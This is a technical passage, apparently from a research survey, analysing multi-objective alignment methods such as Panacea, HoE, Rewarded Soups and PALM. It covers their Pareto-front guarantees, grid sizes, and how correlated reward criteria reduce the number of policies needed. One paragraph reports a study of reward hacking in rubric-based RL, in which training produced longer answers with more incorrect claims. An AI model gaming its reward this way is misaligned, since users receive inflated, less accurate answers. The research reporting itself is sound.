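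Panacea requires little extra storage. A rank-8 LoRA for a seven-billion-parameter model reportedly has nearly 20 million parameters, or about 2.5 million per unit of rank. With k = 8 and twenty objectives, Panacea would have a total rank of 28 and need about 70 million parameters, or 1% of the model.

As in CLP, the parameters are a linear function of the weights, and the mixtures themselves are trained. Each batch uses a new weight vector, which Lee and colleagues say is drawn from a uniform distribution, with extra draws at the vertices, where one objective has all the weight. When twenty objectives are weighted equally, the weight-dependent part of the parameters is about 22% of its size at a vertex, provided the components are orthogonal, as Panacea encourages them to be. The shared components then have to supply much of what a balanced answer needs.

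Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front for almost every weighting. They assume that the model can reach the highest weighted sum at every weight vector and that, at any given weighting, it can represent every possible distribution over answers.

The proof starts with a policy that chooses at random between two others. Its rewards lie between theirs, so the set of achievable rewards is convex and a weighted sum can reach every part of the front. If the trained policy were suboptimal over a region of the simplex with positive volume, its average reward would be below the maximum, so a policy that maximises the average cannot have such a region.

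They describe the assumptions as easy to satisfy, which seems too optimistic. The theorem assumes simultaneous ε-realizability with ε = 0, the property that a developer with many objectives most needs to establish. A few components per matrix are also unlikely to represent every distribution over answers. The theorem applies to a policy that maximises the average exactly, and does not bound how far a real training run falls short.

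In the first two-objective results, on BeaverTails, Panacea achieved a hypervolume of 915 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups. Its front was also better than that of eleven separately trained models. However, Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on the same dataset and found a higher hypervolume for Rewarded Soups. The two groups used different training settings, so it is still unclear which method is better.

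### Ten objectives in one model

Zhong and colleagues then trained one model each on three, four, five and ten objectives. The ten objectives were for answers to be humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated answers showing each trait, and Panacea learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. They scored each objective by the model's loss on held-out answers with that trait, where a lower loss means the model gives those answers a higher probability.

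| Objectives | Test weightings | Hypervolume, Panacea | Hypervolume, Rewarded Soups | Weighted loss, Panacea | Weighted loss, Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 715 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Panacea's weighted loss rises only from 0.42 to 0.47 between three and ten objectives, and Zhong and colleagues see no sign of a plateau. They also report that its advantage over Rewarded Soups grows with the number of objectives, but most of this growth occurs because hypervolume multiplies lengths across objectives. A twelvefold ratio with ten objectives is a factor of about 1.28 per objective, compared with 1.20 for three objectives and 1.33 for five, so the advantage per objective hardly changes.

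Supervised fine-tuning also makes the task easier than balancing rewards. If the data for every trait answer the same instructions, the policy with the lowest weighted loss is

π_w(y | x) = w₁p₁(y | x) + … + w_mp_m(y | x)

where pᵢ is the distribution of answers with trait i. At 50/50 between humorous and formal, the ideal model writes a humorous answer half the time and a formal one the other half. It never has to write an answer that is both.

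A model could even reach a low loss while ignoring its weights. If it always used the equal mixture of all ten traits, it would give every answer at least a tenth of the probability that the matching specialist gives it, so its loss on a whole answer would be at most ln 10, or about 2.3, above the specialist's. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is at most 0.023 per token. The reported losses look like averages per token, and Panacea's lead over Rewarded Soups with ten objectives is 0.19. This lead shows that Panacea fits the ten sets of answers much better than averaged specialists do, but it is weak evidence that the model follows its weights.

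The 715 test weightings are all those whose entries are multiples of 25%, so none gives weight to more than four objectives. Ten use a single objective, 135 use two, 360 use three and 210 use four. The test weightings nearest the centre are at an L1 distance of 1.2 from it.

These test weightings are nevertheless far from most training weightings. A uniform draw over ten objectives puts on average only 40% of its weight on any given four, so its average distance from a test weighting on those four is at least 1.2. The model had to generalize from broad mixtures and single traits to sparse combinations. Training on rewards at the same weightings would show how well this generalization works when the objectives conflict within a single answer.

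### Experts at chosen weightings

Li, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* that no single model can be best at every weighting. Their method, HoE, places several small experts at different points of the simplex and switches between them. Building and using HoE takes four steps.

1. The program subtracts the starting model's parameters from those of each single-objective specialist, and compresses the difference into a LoRA adapter.
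2. It merges the specialists in chosen proportions, such as 50/50, to make further adapters for intermediate weightings. The merging is non-linear. It strengthens changes that help several objectives and weakens those that conflict.
3. Reinforcement learning trains small routers, one per chosen weighting, while the adapters stay fixed. For each input and each layer, a router decides how much of each nearby adapter to use. Its training targets the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from a reference score, which can reach parts of a front that a weighted sum misses.
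4. When a user supplies weights, the program finds the m nearest experts, writes the user's weights as an average of theirs, and blends the routers in those proportions.

The last step does not always have a solution. Suppose there are two objectives and the experts are at 50/50, 60/40 and 100/0. The two experts nearest to 70/30 are 60/40 and 50/50, and no weighted average of those is 70/30. The experts therefore have to be evenly spread.

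In a test with two objectives, adding one intermediate adapter improved the Pareto front near that adapter's weighting but left gaps elsewhere. Adding a router as well nearly completed the front. Adding two adapters without a router brought the front close to that of separately trained models.

A line segment needs few intermediate experts, but the number grows quickly in higher dimensions. Li and colleagues found that chat objectives need adapters of about rank 128, or roughly 320 million parameters each for a seven-billion-parameter model. Twenty such adapters are almost as large as the model, and adding one at the midpoint of each of the 190 pairs would take about 61 billion more parameters. Routers are far smaller, but each needs its own training run at its own weighting, so a developer who wants them close together would again need as many runs as a cover requires.

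The experiments cover 14 objectives and 200 weightings in total, but at most five objectives at once. Those five are an answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li and colleagues tabulate scores for three weightings, which range from 20% on each objective to 33% each on complexity and verbosity and 11% on each of the others. The table below gives weighted scores calculated from theirs, and the change in the complexity and verbosity scores between the first and last weightings.

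| Method | Score at equal weights | Score at last weighting | Change in complexity | Change in verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoE | 62.1 | 55.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 61.1 | 54.0 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 60.0 | 53.8 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Rewarded Soups | 58.2 | 51.6 | +3.2 | +2.4 |

HoE has the highest weighted score at both weightings, but its answers change least when the weights change. It leads because it scores well on every objective, much as a strong ordinary agent can lead on hypervolume. The three weightings are close together, and each gives every objective at least 11%, so they do not test sparse requests.

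### The number of objectives tested together

A study can include many more objectives in total than it trades off in one model, so the table lists the two numbers separately. The numbers for Bone Soups come from the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Objectives in total | Most in one model | Weightings tested with that many | Relation to the training weightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
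| Rewarded Soups | at least 16 | 5 | 1 | absent, since training uses only the vertices |
| CLP | 3 | 3 | 13 | training draws at random from the whole triangle |
| Panacea | 11 | 10 | 715 | vertices included, the rest mostly far from the random draws |
| Bone Soups | 5 | 3 | 13 | training uses only one mixture per objective |
| HoE | 14 | 5 | 3 tabulated | new only where no expert has the same weighting |

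The five objectives for Rewarded Soups are captioning metrics, and its largest test on a language model combined four objectives. CLP's training drew 30,000 random weightings from a triangle of possible weightings, so every test weighting was close to one used in training. Its success at intermediate weightings is therefore weak evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar ones.

Panacea's ten-objective model has the most objectives in the table, and more than the two or three in the prompt-based experiments. However, its tests gave non-zero weight to at most four objectives at once. The maximum for any language model in the table is five, reached by HoE and by Panacea's five-objective model, whose test grid includes one weighting that uses all five.

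## Needing fewer weights when preferences are sparse or objectives correlated

The grid counts so far are based on the assumptions that users may request any weighting and that each objective can vary independently of the rest. A developer may need far fewer weightings if users care about only a few objectives at a time, or if many objectives rise and fall together. Early training runs can also show where further runs would be redundant.

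### Requests that name only a few objectives

To count the weightings at H = 10 that use at most three of 20 objectives, choose the objectives and then divide ten units of weight among them so that each gets at least one unit. There are 9 ways to divide the units between two objectives and 36 ways among three, so the total is

20 + 190 × 9 + 1,140 × 36 = 42,770

The table gives the same count for other limits, and for the 89 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues used.

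| Objectives with non-zero weight | 20 objectives | 89 objectives |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 1,730 | 35,333 |
| At most 3 | 42,770 | 4,123,637 |
| At most 4 | 449,750 | about 209 million |
| At most 5 | 2,403,254 | about 5.4 billion |
| Any number | 20,030,010 | about 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The saving is much larger at a fixed radius. Seven divisions are enough for a radius of 0.2 within a triangle of three objectives, however many other objectives exist. A grid of 18,260 weightings therefore covers every request that involves at most three of the twenty objectives, while the full grid at that radius has about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ weightings. Training a model at each of the 18,260 would take about 19 years on one processor, or a week on a thousand, at the speed of Lee and colleagues' separate runs.

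Kim and colleagues extend their portfolio algorithm, PALM, to this case by building a grid for every possible set of k objectives and searching all the grids together. They prove that the resulting portfolio has at most

k · (em/k)^k · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(3/α))^(k−1)

policies, where e is about 2.718 and μ and α set the precision. At any weighting with at most k non-zero weights, the portfolio loses at most a proportion 12μ of the best reward, plus a fixed amount of 6(kαR_max + μf_max).

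For 20 objectives, k = 3 and μ = α = 0.01, the bound is about 2 × 10¹¹ policies, far above the 18,260 that the evenly spaced grid needs for a loss of at most 0.2. The bound is still useful for showing how the number of policies grows with the number of objectives, m. It is proportional to m³, so doubling m multiplies it by eight. The paper's general bound, with the same allowances for loss, is about 7 × 10⁵³ policies for 20 objectives.

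### Small weights that matter together

A user may care mainly about three objectives but still give some weight to the others. If a share τ of the weight lies outside the k largest entries, the nearest weighting with only k non-zero entries is at an L1 distance of 2τ. When weightings over twenty objectives are drawn uniformly, about 59% of the weight lies outside the top three on average, so the average distance is about 1.17. At that distance, the transfer bound does not limit the loss.

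Suppose a user gives 22% of the total weight to each of three main objectives and 2% to each of the other seventeen. Policy A scores 0.9 on the main three and 0.4 on the rest, while policy B scores 0.8 on everything. B is better for this user, with a weighted reward of 0.80 against 0.73. If the developer drops the small weights, A appears better, at 0.90 against 0.80. Each small weight changes the comparison by at most 0.008, but the seventeen together reverse it.

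Checklists used in training can have a similar imbalance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria about what an answer should include carry 90.2% of the weight, and those about what it should avoid carry 8.6%. Training raised scores on the first kind, but answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The analysis is correlational, so it does not show that the imbalance caused these problems. Still, a sparse approximation that dropped the criteria about what to avoid would remove the only part of the reward that directly penalises such faults.

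One remedy is to add an objective that averages all twenty. A request then assigns weights to up to three named objectives and to the average. If weights are multiples of 10%, there are 145,551 such weightings. One of them exactly matches the preferences of the user in the example, with 20% on each main objective and 40% on the average. The remedy works less well if the small weights are concentrated on one kind of criterion, such as faults to avoid, because those criteria would need their own average.

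In the example, the small weights matter because policy A is worse on all seventeen objectives. If it were 0.4 better on about half of them and 0.4 worse on the others, the effects would largely cancel.

### Objectives whose scores move together

In the derivation of the transfer bound, the loss is at most (v − w)·(s(π_v) − s(π_w)), the dot product of the change in weights and the difference in average scores. Moving weight between two objectives doesn't change this bound if the gap between their average scores is the same for every policy.

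Suppose twenty objectives form four groups of five, and scores within a group always move together. Then only the total weight on each group affects which policy is best. A grid over the four totals with H = 10 has 286 weightings and a radius of 0.2.

Real groups are less tidy. Let ρ be the most by which any objective's change in score, between any two policies, differs from the average change in its group. The loss is then at most

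(L1 distance between the group totals) + ρ · (L1 distance between v and w)

The second term cannot exceed 2ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the 286 policies keep the loss to at most 0.3 at every weighting of the twenty objectives.

Developers usually measure correlation across answers from one model, but this bound depends on differences between trained policies. Training favours answers that the rewards score differently, so objectives that look almost identical at first can diverge. For example, suppose two rewards are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Among 1,000 answers, the largest gap in favour of the first reward is about 1.4, compared with about 4.6 if the rewards were independent. A correlation of 0.9 therefore leaves almost a third as much room for a trade-off as independent rewards would.

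### How correlated principles and criteria are

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations among 185 written principles by having a Llama-3-8B model use each one to choose the better of two answers in 1,800 conversations. It grouped principles that led to similar choices and found six clusters, including one on harm minimisation and one on ethics, freedoms and rights. If the total weight on each cluster were enough to describe every useful weighting, a grid of radius 0.2 would have 15,504 points. However, the clusters show only that some principles are more closely related than others, and principles within a cluster may still conflict.

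They also cut Anthropic's 58 principles to 15 and trained a model with each set. The model trained with the shorter list did better against jailbreaks (0.679 versus 0.580), which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and slightly worse on misuse (0.688 versus 0.700). Many principles were therefore redundant for training one fixed model. The experiment did not vary the weights, so it does not show whether a user who emphasised one of the missing principles would notice its absence.

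Other studies use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of scores varies most. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction, the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

estimates the number of independent directions. It equals 4 if four directions share the variance equally and the rest have none. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that one direction accounted for 71% of the variance in nine scores for conversations, and describes the nine as behaving like about one axis. By the formula, that share gives a ratio between 1.7 and 1.9. A revised set of eleven scores, described as having about three axes, has a ratio of at most 2.9.

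Part of the correlation may come from a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of an answer affects the scores it gives for separate qualities. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After the analysis removed this shared quality, the average correlation was 0.26. With a halo effect, fewer weightings can cover the measured reward, but the qualities that the scores are meant to measure may still conflict.

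Evidence from different models is closer to what the loss bound requires. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) fitted one principal component to all but one of a set of alignment evaluations and used it to successfully predict models' scores on the one left out. This suggests that some behavioural tendencies affect many evaluations. It does not show how far a developer could make scores on the evaluations diverge by weighting them differently.

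*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats all the criteria in a checklist as signs of a single underlying quality. The method estimates that quality from the pattern of passes and failures, so it can judge fewer criteria. Across four test sets, the trained model's average score on the criteria was 1.7 points higher than with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. If one quality explained every criterion, a user would have no trade-off to control.

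Some sets of rewards are less redundant. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) measured five rewards for generated images. The aesthetic score was almost uncorrelated with the others, including human preference (0.01) and a measure of how well the image matches its description (−0.07), so it needs its own weight. Harmlessness and helpfulness also need separate weights, because their rank correlation was about −0.65 in Lee and colleagues' data.

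Correlation also changes the effective weights. Five nearly identical criteria weighted at 5% each act like one criterion weighted at 25%. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adjusts the weights using the covariance of the scores, so that overlapping criteria do not count several times.

### A principle that matters on few prompts

Average correlations can hide conflicts with a principle that rarely applies. Suppose a principle about medical advice applies to 1% of prompts, and on those it always favors the less helpful answer. If it is neutral elsewhere, its overall correlation with helpfulness is −0.1. If a judge must always choose an answer, and does so at random when the principle does not apply, the correlation is −0.01, which a sample of 1,800 conversations is too small to distinguish from zero.

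Kyrychenko and colleagues found that principles on medical caution and on not giving financial advice each matched human choices 51.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This may be because these principles are rarely relevant, although they did not test that explanation. Their selection method keeps principles with strong links to others, so it tends to drop those that rarely apply. It dropped medical caution when it cut the list from 58 principles to 15. The model trained on those 15 still did slightly better on medical caution than the model trained on all 58, but the test used general harmlessness prompts, so it provides little evidence about medical ones.

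Average reward hides the same problem. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the principle affects 1% of prompts, any two policies' average scores on it differ by at most 0.01. A user who puts all the weight on the principle therefore loses at most 0.01 of average reward, even under a policy that gets every medical answer wrong. The developer has to measure such a principle on the prompts where it applies, and check for conflicts there before merging it with others.

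### PALM's grid and lazy search

Grouping objectives requires knowing in advance which ones are correlated. PALM instead learns from the policies it has already trained. It starts with a grid of candidate weightings but trains policies for only some of them.

The grid is finer where a small change would be large in proportion to the weight. Kim and colleagues point out that an evenly spaced grid with steps of 10% may answer a request for 95/5 with 90/10, which doubles the smaller weight. A purely proportional grid would need endlessly many points near zero. PALM therefore combines the two. It scales each weight vector so that its largest entry is 1, and lets every other entry be one of

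0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)², …, 1

before rescaling the vector to sum to 1. With α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, there are seven possible values. For two objectives, the smaller weight can then be 0%, 17%, 22%, 28%, 35%, 43% or 50%, which gives 13 weightings in all. In general, q possible values give q^m − (q − 1)^m weightings, because at least one entry must equal 1.

The lazy search keeps two numbers for each weighting. The first is the highest weighted reward that any policy trained so far achieves there. Computing it requires no new training, because each policy's average scores are already known and only the weights in the sum change. The second is an upper bound on opt(w), which comes mainly from convexity. If the two numbers are close enough, the search certifies that weighting. Otherwise, it trains a policy at the weighting with the largest gap and updates both numbers for every weighting.

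For example, suppose the developer has trained at 0/100, 50/50 and 100/0, and obtained the invented frank, cautious and refusing assistants, with rewards of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.90. The weighting 30/70 is 40% of the way from 50/50 to 0/100, so by convexity no policy can earn more than 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75 at 30/70. The frank assistant earns 0.69, so using it loses at most 0.06. The table gives the same calculation for the eight remaining weightings.

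| Weighting | Best reward so far | Upper bound | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/90 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 20/80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 30/70 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 40/60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 60/40 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 70/30 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 80/20 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 90/10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

If the developer accepts a loss of 0.1, three training runs are enough for all eleven weightings. With a limit of 0.05, the search needs a fourth run, at 70/30, which produces the refusing assistant again. This lowers the upper bounds at 60/40 and 80/20 to 0.655 and 0.74, which certifies both. A fifth run, at 30/70, produces the frank assistant again and certifies the remaining weightings. The search uses five runs instead of eleven, and a pruning step removes the two duplicate assistants.

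These certificates assume that each run finds the best policy at its weighting. If a run falls short by η, the true upper bound may be higher by as much as η. Noise can also affect how many runs the search needs. On a mathematics task with a grid of 13 weightings and no allowance for loss, five repetitions of the same search took between 6 and 13 runs each.

### Nineteen rewards reduced to four

Kim and colleagues combined the search with a smaller set of objectives in an experiment on prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset for training helpful assistants. ArmoRM, a reward model, scored each answer on 19 qualities. They computed the correlations among these scores on 2,000 answers, set aside verbosity and complexity, and compared all 2,380 sets of four from the remaining 17. They kept coherence, safety, code readability and a rating called Prometheus, the set whose correlation matrix had the largest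 determinant. The determinant is 1 when the scores are uncorrelated and approaches 0 when some scores nearly determine others.

They then ran PALM on the four objectives with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model at several levels of precision. The table gives the size of each grid, the loss the search allowed, and the number of policies it trained. Ranges come from three repetitions.

| Grid size | Allowed loss in the search | Policies trained |
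|---|---|---|
| 1,105 | 25% + 0.075 | 6 |
| 1,695 | 24% + 0.070 | 7 |
| 3,439 | 20% + 0.050 | 9 |
| 6,095 | 15% + 0.040 | 9–13 |
| 14,911 | 12% + 0.030 | 11–12 |

The grid grew more than thirteenfold while the number of training runs about doubled. On the largest grid, PALM avoided 99.92% of the possible runs and kept five policies. The percentage avoided depends heavily on the allowed loss. In a safety task with two objectives and no loss allowed, PALM trained at 8 of 25 weightings.

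The next table gives the worst loss on 50 test weightings of the four objectives, as a percentage of the reward that a separately trained policy earned.

| Policies kept | PALM | Evenly spaced weightings | Random weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 15.9% | 43.4% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

PALM had a larger training budget here because the other two methods trained only the policies they kept. A fairer comparison used the same search on an evenly spaced grid, with 10 to 12 training runs. Its worst loss with five policies was 9.8%, so the search and pruning account for more than half of PALM's advantage, and the hybrid grid accounts for the rest. The evidence here is experimental because the theoretical guarantee assumes nonnegative rewards, and these rewards could be negative.

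Kim and colleagues then scored the same policies on all 19 qualities. The worst loss rose from 17.6% to 20.6% with two policies, and from 14.2% to 16.7% with three. They describe this decline in performance as moderate.

This test included few requests that the four objectives would serve badly. Of its 100 weightings, 50 were the original ones, which put zero weight on the other 15 qualities. Another 40 were drawn uniformly over all 19 qualities, which nearly always produces broad mixtures. The chance that any of these 40 gave more than half the weight to a single quality is about 0.3%. The last ten were drawn from Dir(0.25), and each had about an 11% chance of doing so. On average, then, only about one of the 100 weightings gave most of its weight to a quality that PALM had not trained on.

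The results are good evidence that a few policies can serve users with balanced preferences over many correlated rewards. They are little evidence about a user who puts 80% of the weight on verbosity, which the researchers set aside before choosing the four objectives. To test that case, one could train 15 more policies, one for each missing quality, and measure how far the portfolio falls short of them.

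### Corner weights and several policies

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning had already developed a way to choose training weights from earlier results. It uses corner weights, which are the weights where the best policy trained so far changes. For the frank and refusing assistants, this happens at about 53/47, where both score 0.527. The vertices of the simplex are also corner weights.

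The largest possible improvement always lies at a corner, meaning a vertex of a region of weights where one stored policy is best. Within such a region, that policy's reward is linear in the weights. The best achievable reward is convex in the weights, so the gap between the best achievable reward and the stored policy's reward is also convex and is largest at a vertex.

In the example, training at 53/47 finds the cautious assistant and creates new corners at 33/67 and 67/33. Training at these corners brings no improvement, which proves that for every weighting, including those between grid points, one of the three assistants is optimal. This search takes five runs, as did the stricter PALM search, but PALM certified only eleven weightings, each with a loss of up to 0.05. With a KL penalty, the best policy usually differs at every weighting, so a corner search also has to stop at some tolerated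 loss.

Optimistic linear support chooses the corner where the upper bounds allow the largest improvement. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) combines this method with generalized policy improvement (GPI), in which an agent takes the action that looks best under any of its stored policies. In a small treasure-hunting game, the agent was optimal at every weighting from the third iteration on. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) presents GPI-LS, which instead chooses the corner where GPI guarantees the largest improvement.

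Both approaches still scale badly with the number of objectives. Suppose twenty specialists each score 1 on their own objective and 0.3 on the others. Every set of objectives then has a corner where its members share the weight equally, so there are 1,048,575 corners after only twenty training runs. PALM's grid grows even faster. With the 16 possible values used for HelpSteer, twenty objectives would give about 9 × 10²³ weightings, too many for a program to list. Limiting each weighting to at most three objectives reduces the grid to 724,870, which a program can check easily.

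*C-MORL* (2024) looks for gaps between the rewards of existing policies instead of searching over weights. It trains several initial policies and selects those in sparsely covered parts of the Pareto front. It then extends the front from each selected policy by raising one objective while constraints limit the loss on the others. The computation needed to choose policies grows only linearly, and experiments included up to nine objectives. However, a small gap in rewards does not guarantee low loss, because a better policy may exist beyond the front found so far.

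### What a single conditioned policy can use

Having fewer weightings also helps a single conditioned policy. A run over 30,000 prompts could visit each of the 18,260 weightings for up to three objectives once or twice. That is not enough to make the policy optimal at each one, but every possible request would have a training example nearby.

A developer can also reduce the number of weights that the network receives. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network on a few mixtures of the original rewards. Their traffic-light task has 16 objectives, the waiting times in 16 lanes, which they reduce to four. They learn the mixtures during training, while a second network learns to reconstruct the original rewards from them.

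Every original reward has a positive weight in every mixture, and the weights in each mixture sum to 1. Positive weights ensure that a policy on the front for the mixtures is also on the front for the original rewards, because another policy that improved one original reward without lowering any other would raise every mixture. Ordinary principal components don't guarantee this because they can contain negative weights. For example, a component such as helpfulness minus harmlessness would reward a model for becoming more harmful.

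The reduced version reached 37.9 times the hypervolume of the same algorithm with all 16 objectives. Over 16 dimensions, that is a factor of about 1.26 per objective. Principal components gave a hypervolume of zero, as did the new method without the condition on positive weights.

Combining objectives into a few mixtures limits the weights a user can choose. If each mixture averages five of twenty objectives equally, no objective can receive more than 20% of the weight, so a user cannot give harmlessness 80%. Park and Sung tested preferences spread evenly over the four mixtures, so they did not measure the effect of this limit.

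Corner selection can also choose training weights for policies trained with PPO. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) keeps the corner rule from GPI-LS but replaces its value-based training with a multi-objective form of PPO. The same rule could choose weights for training a language model. It would select weightings where reward could still improve, unlike MAESTRO's adversary, which targets low reward.

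The certificates are harder to transfer. They assume that a trained policy keeps its average scores, but training a shared network at one corner can lower its reward at another. The network's scores also change with the weights in its input, so measuring it at 30/70 does not show how it behaves at 40/60.

A developer can avoid both problems by freezing the finished network and measuring its scores at a fixed list of inputs. For each request, the system then uses the input whose measured scores give the highest weighted reward, even if that input differs from the user's weights. This turns the network into a portfolio, so PALM's calculations apply to it as they do to separate models. The upper bounds still require some separately optimised policies.
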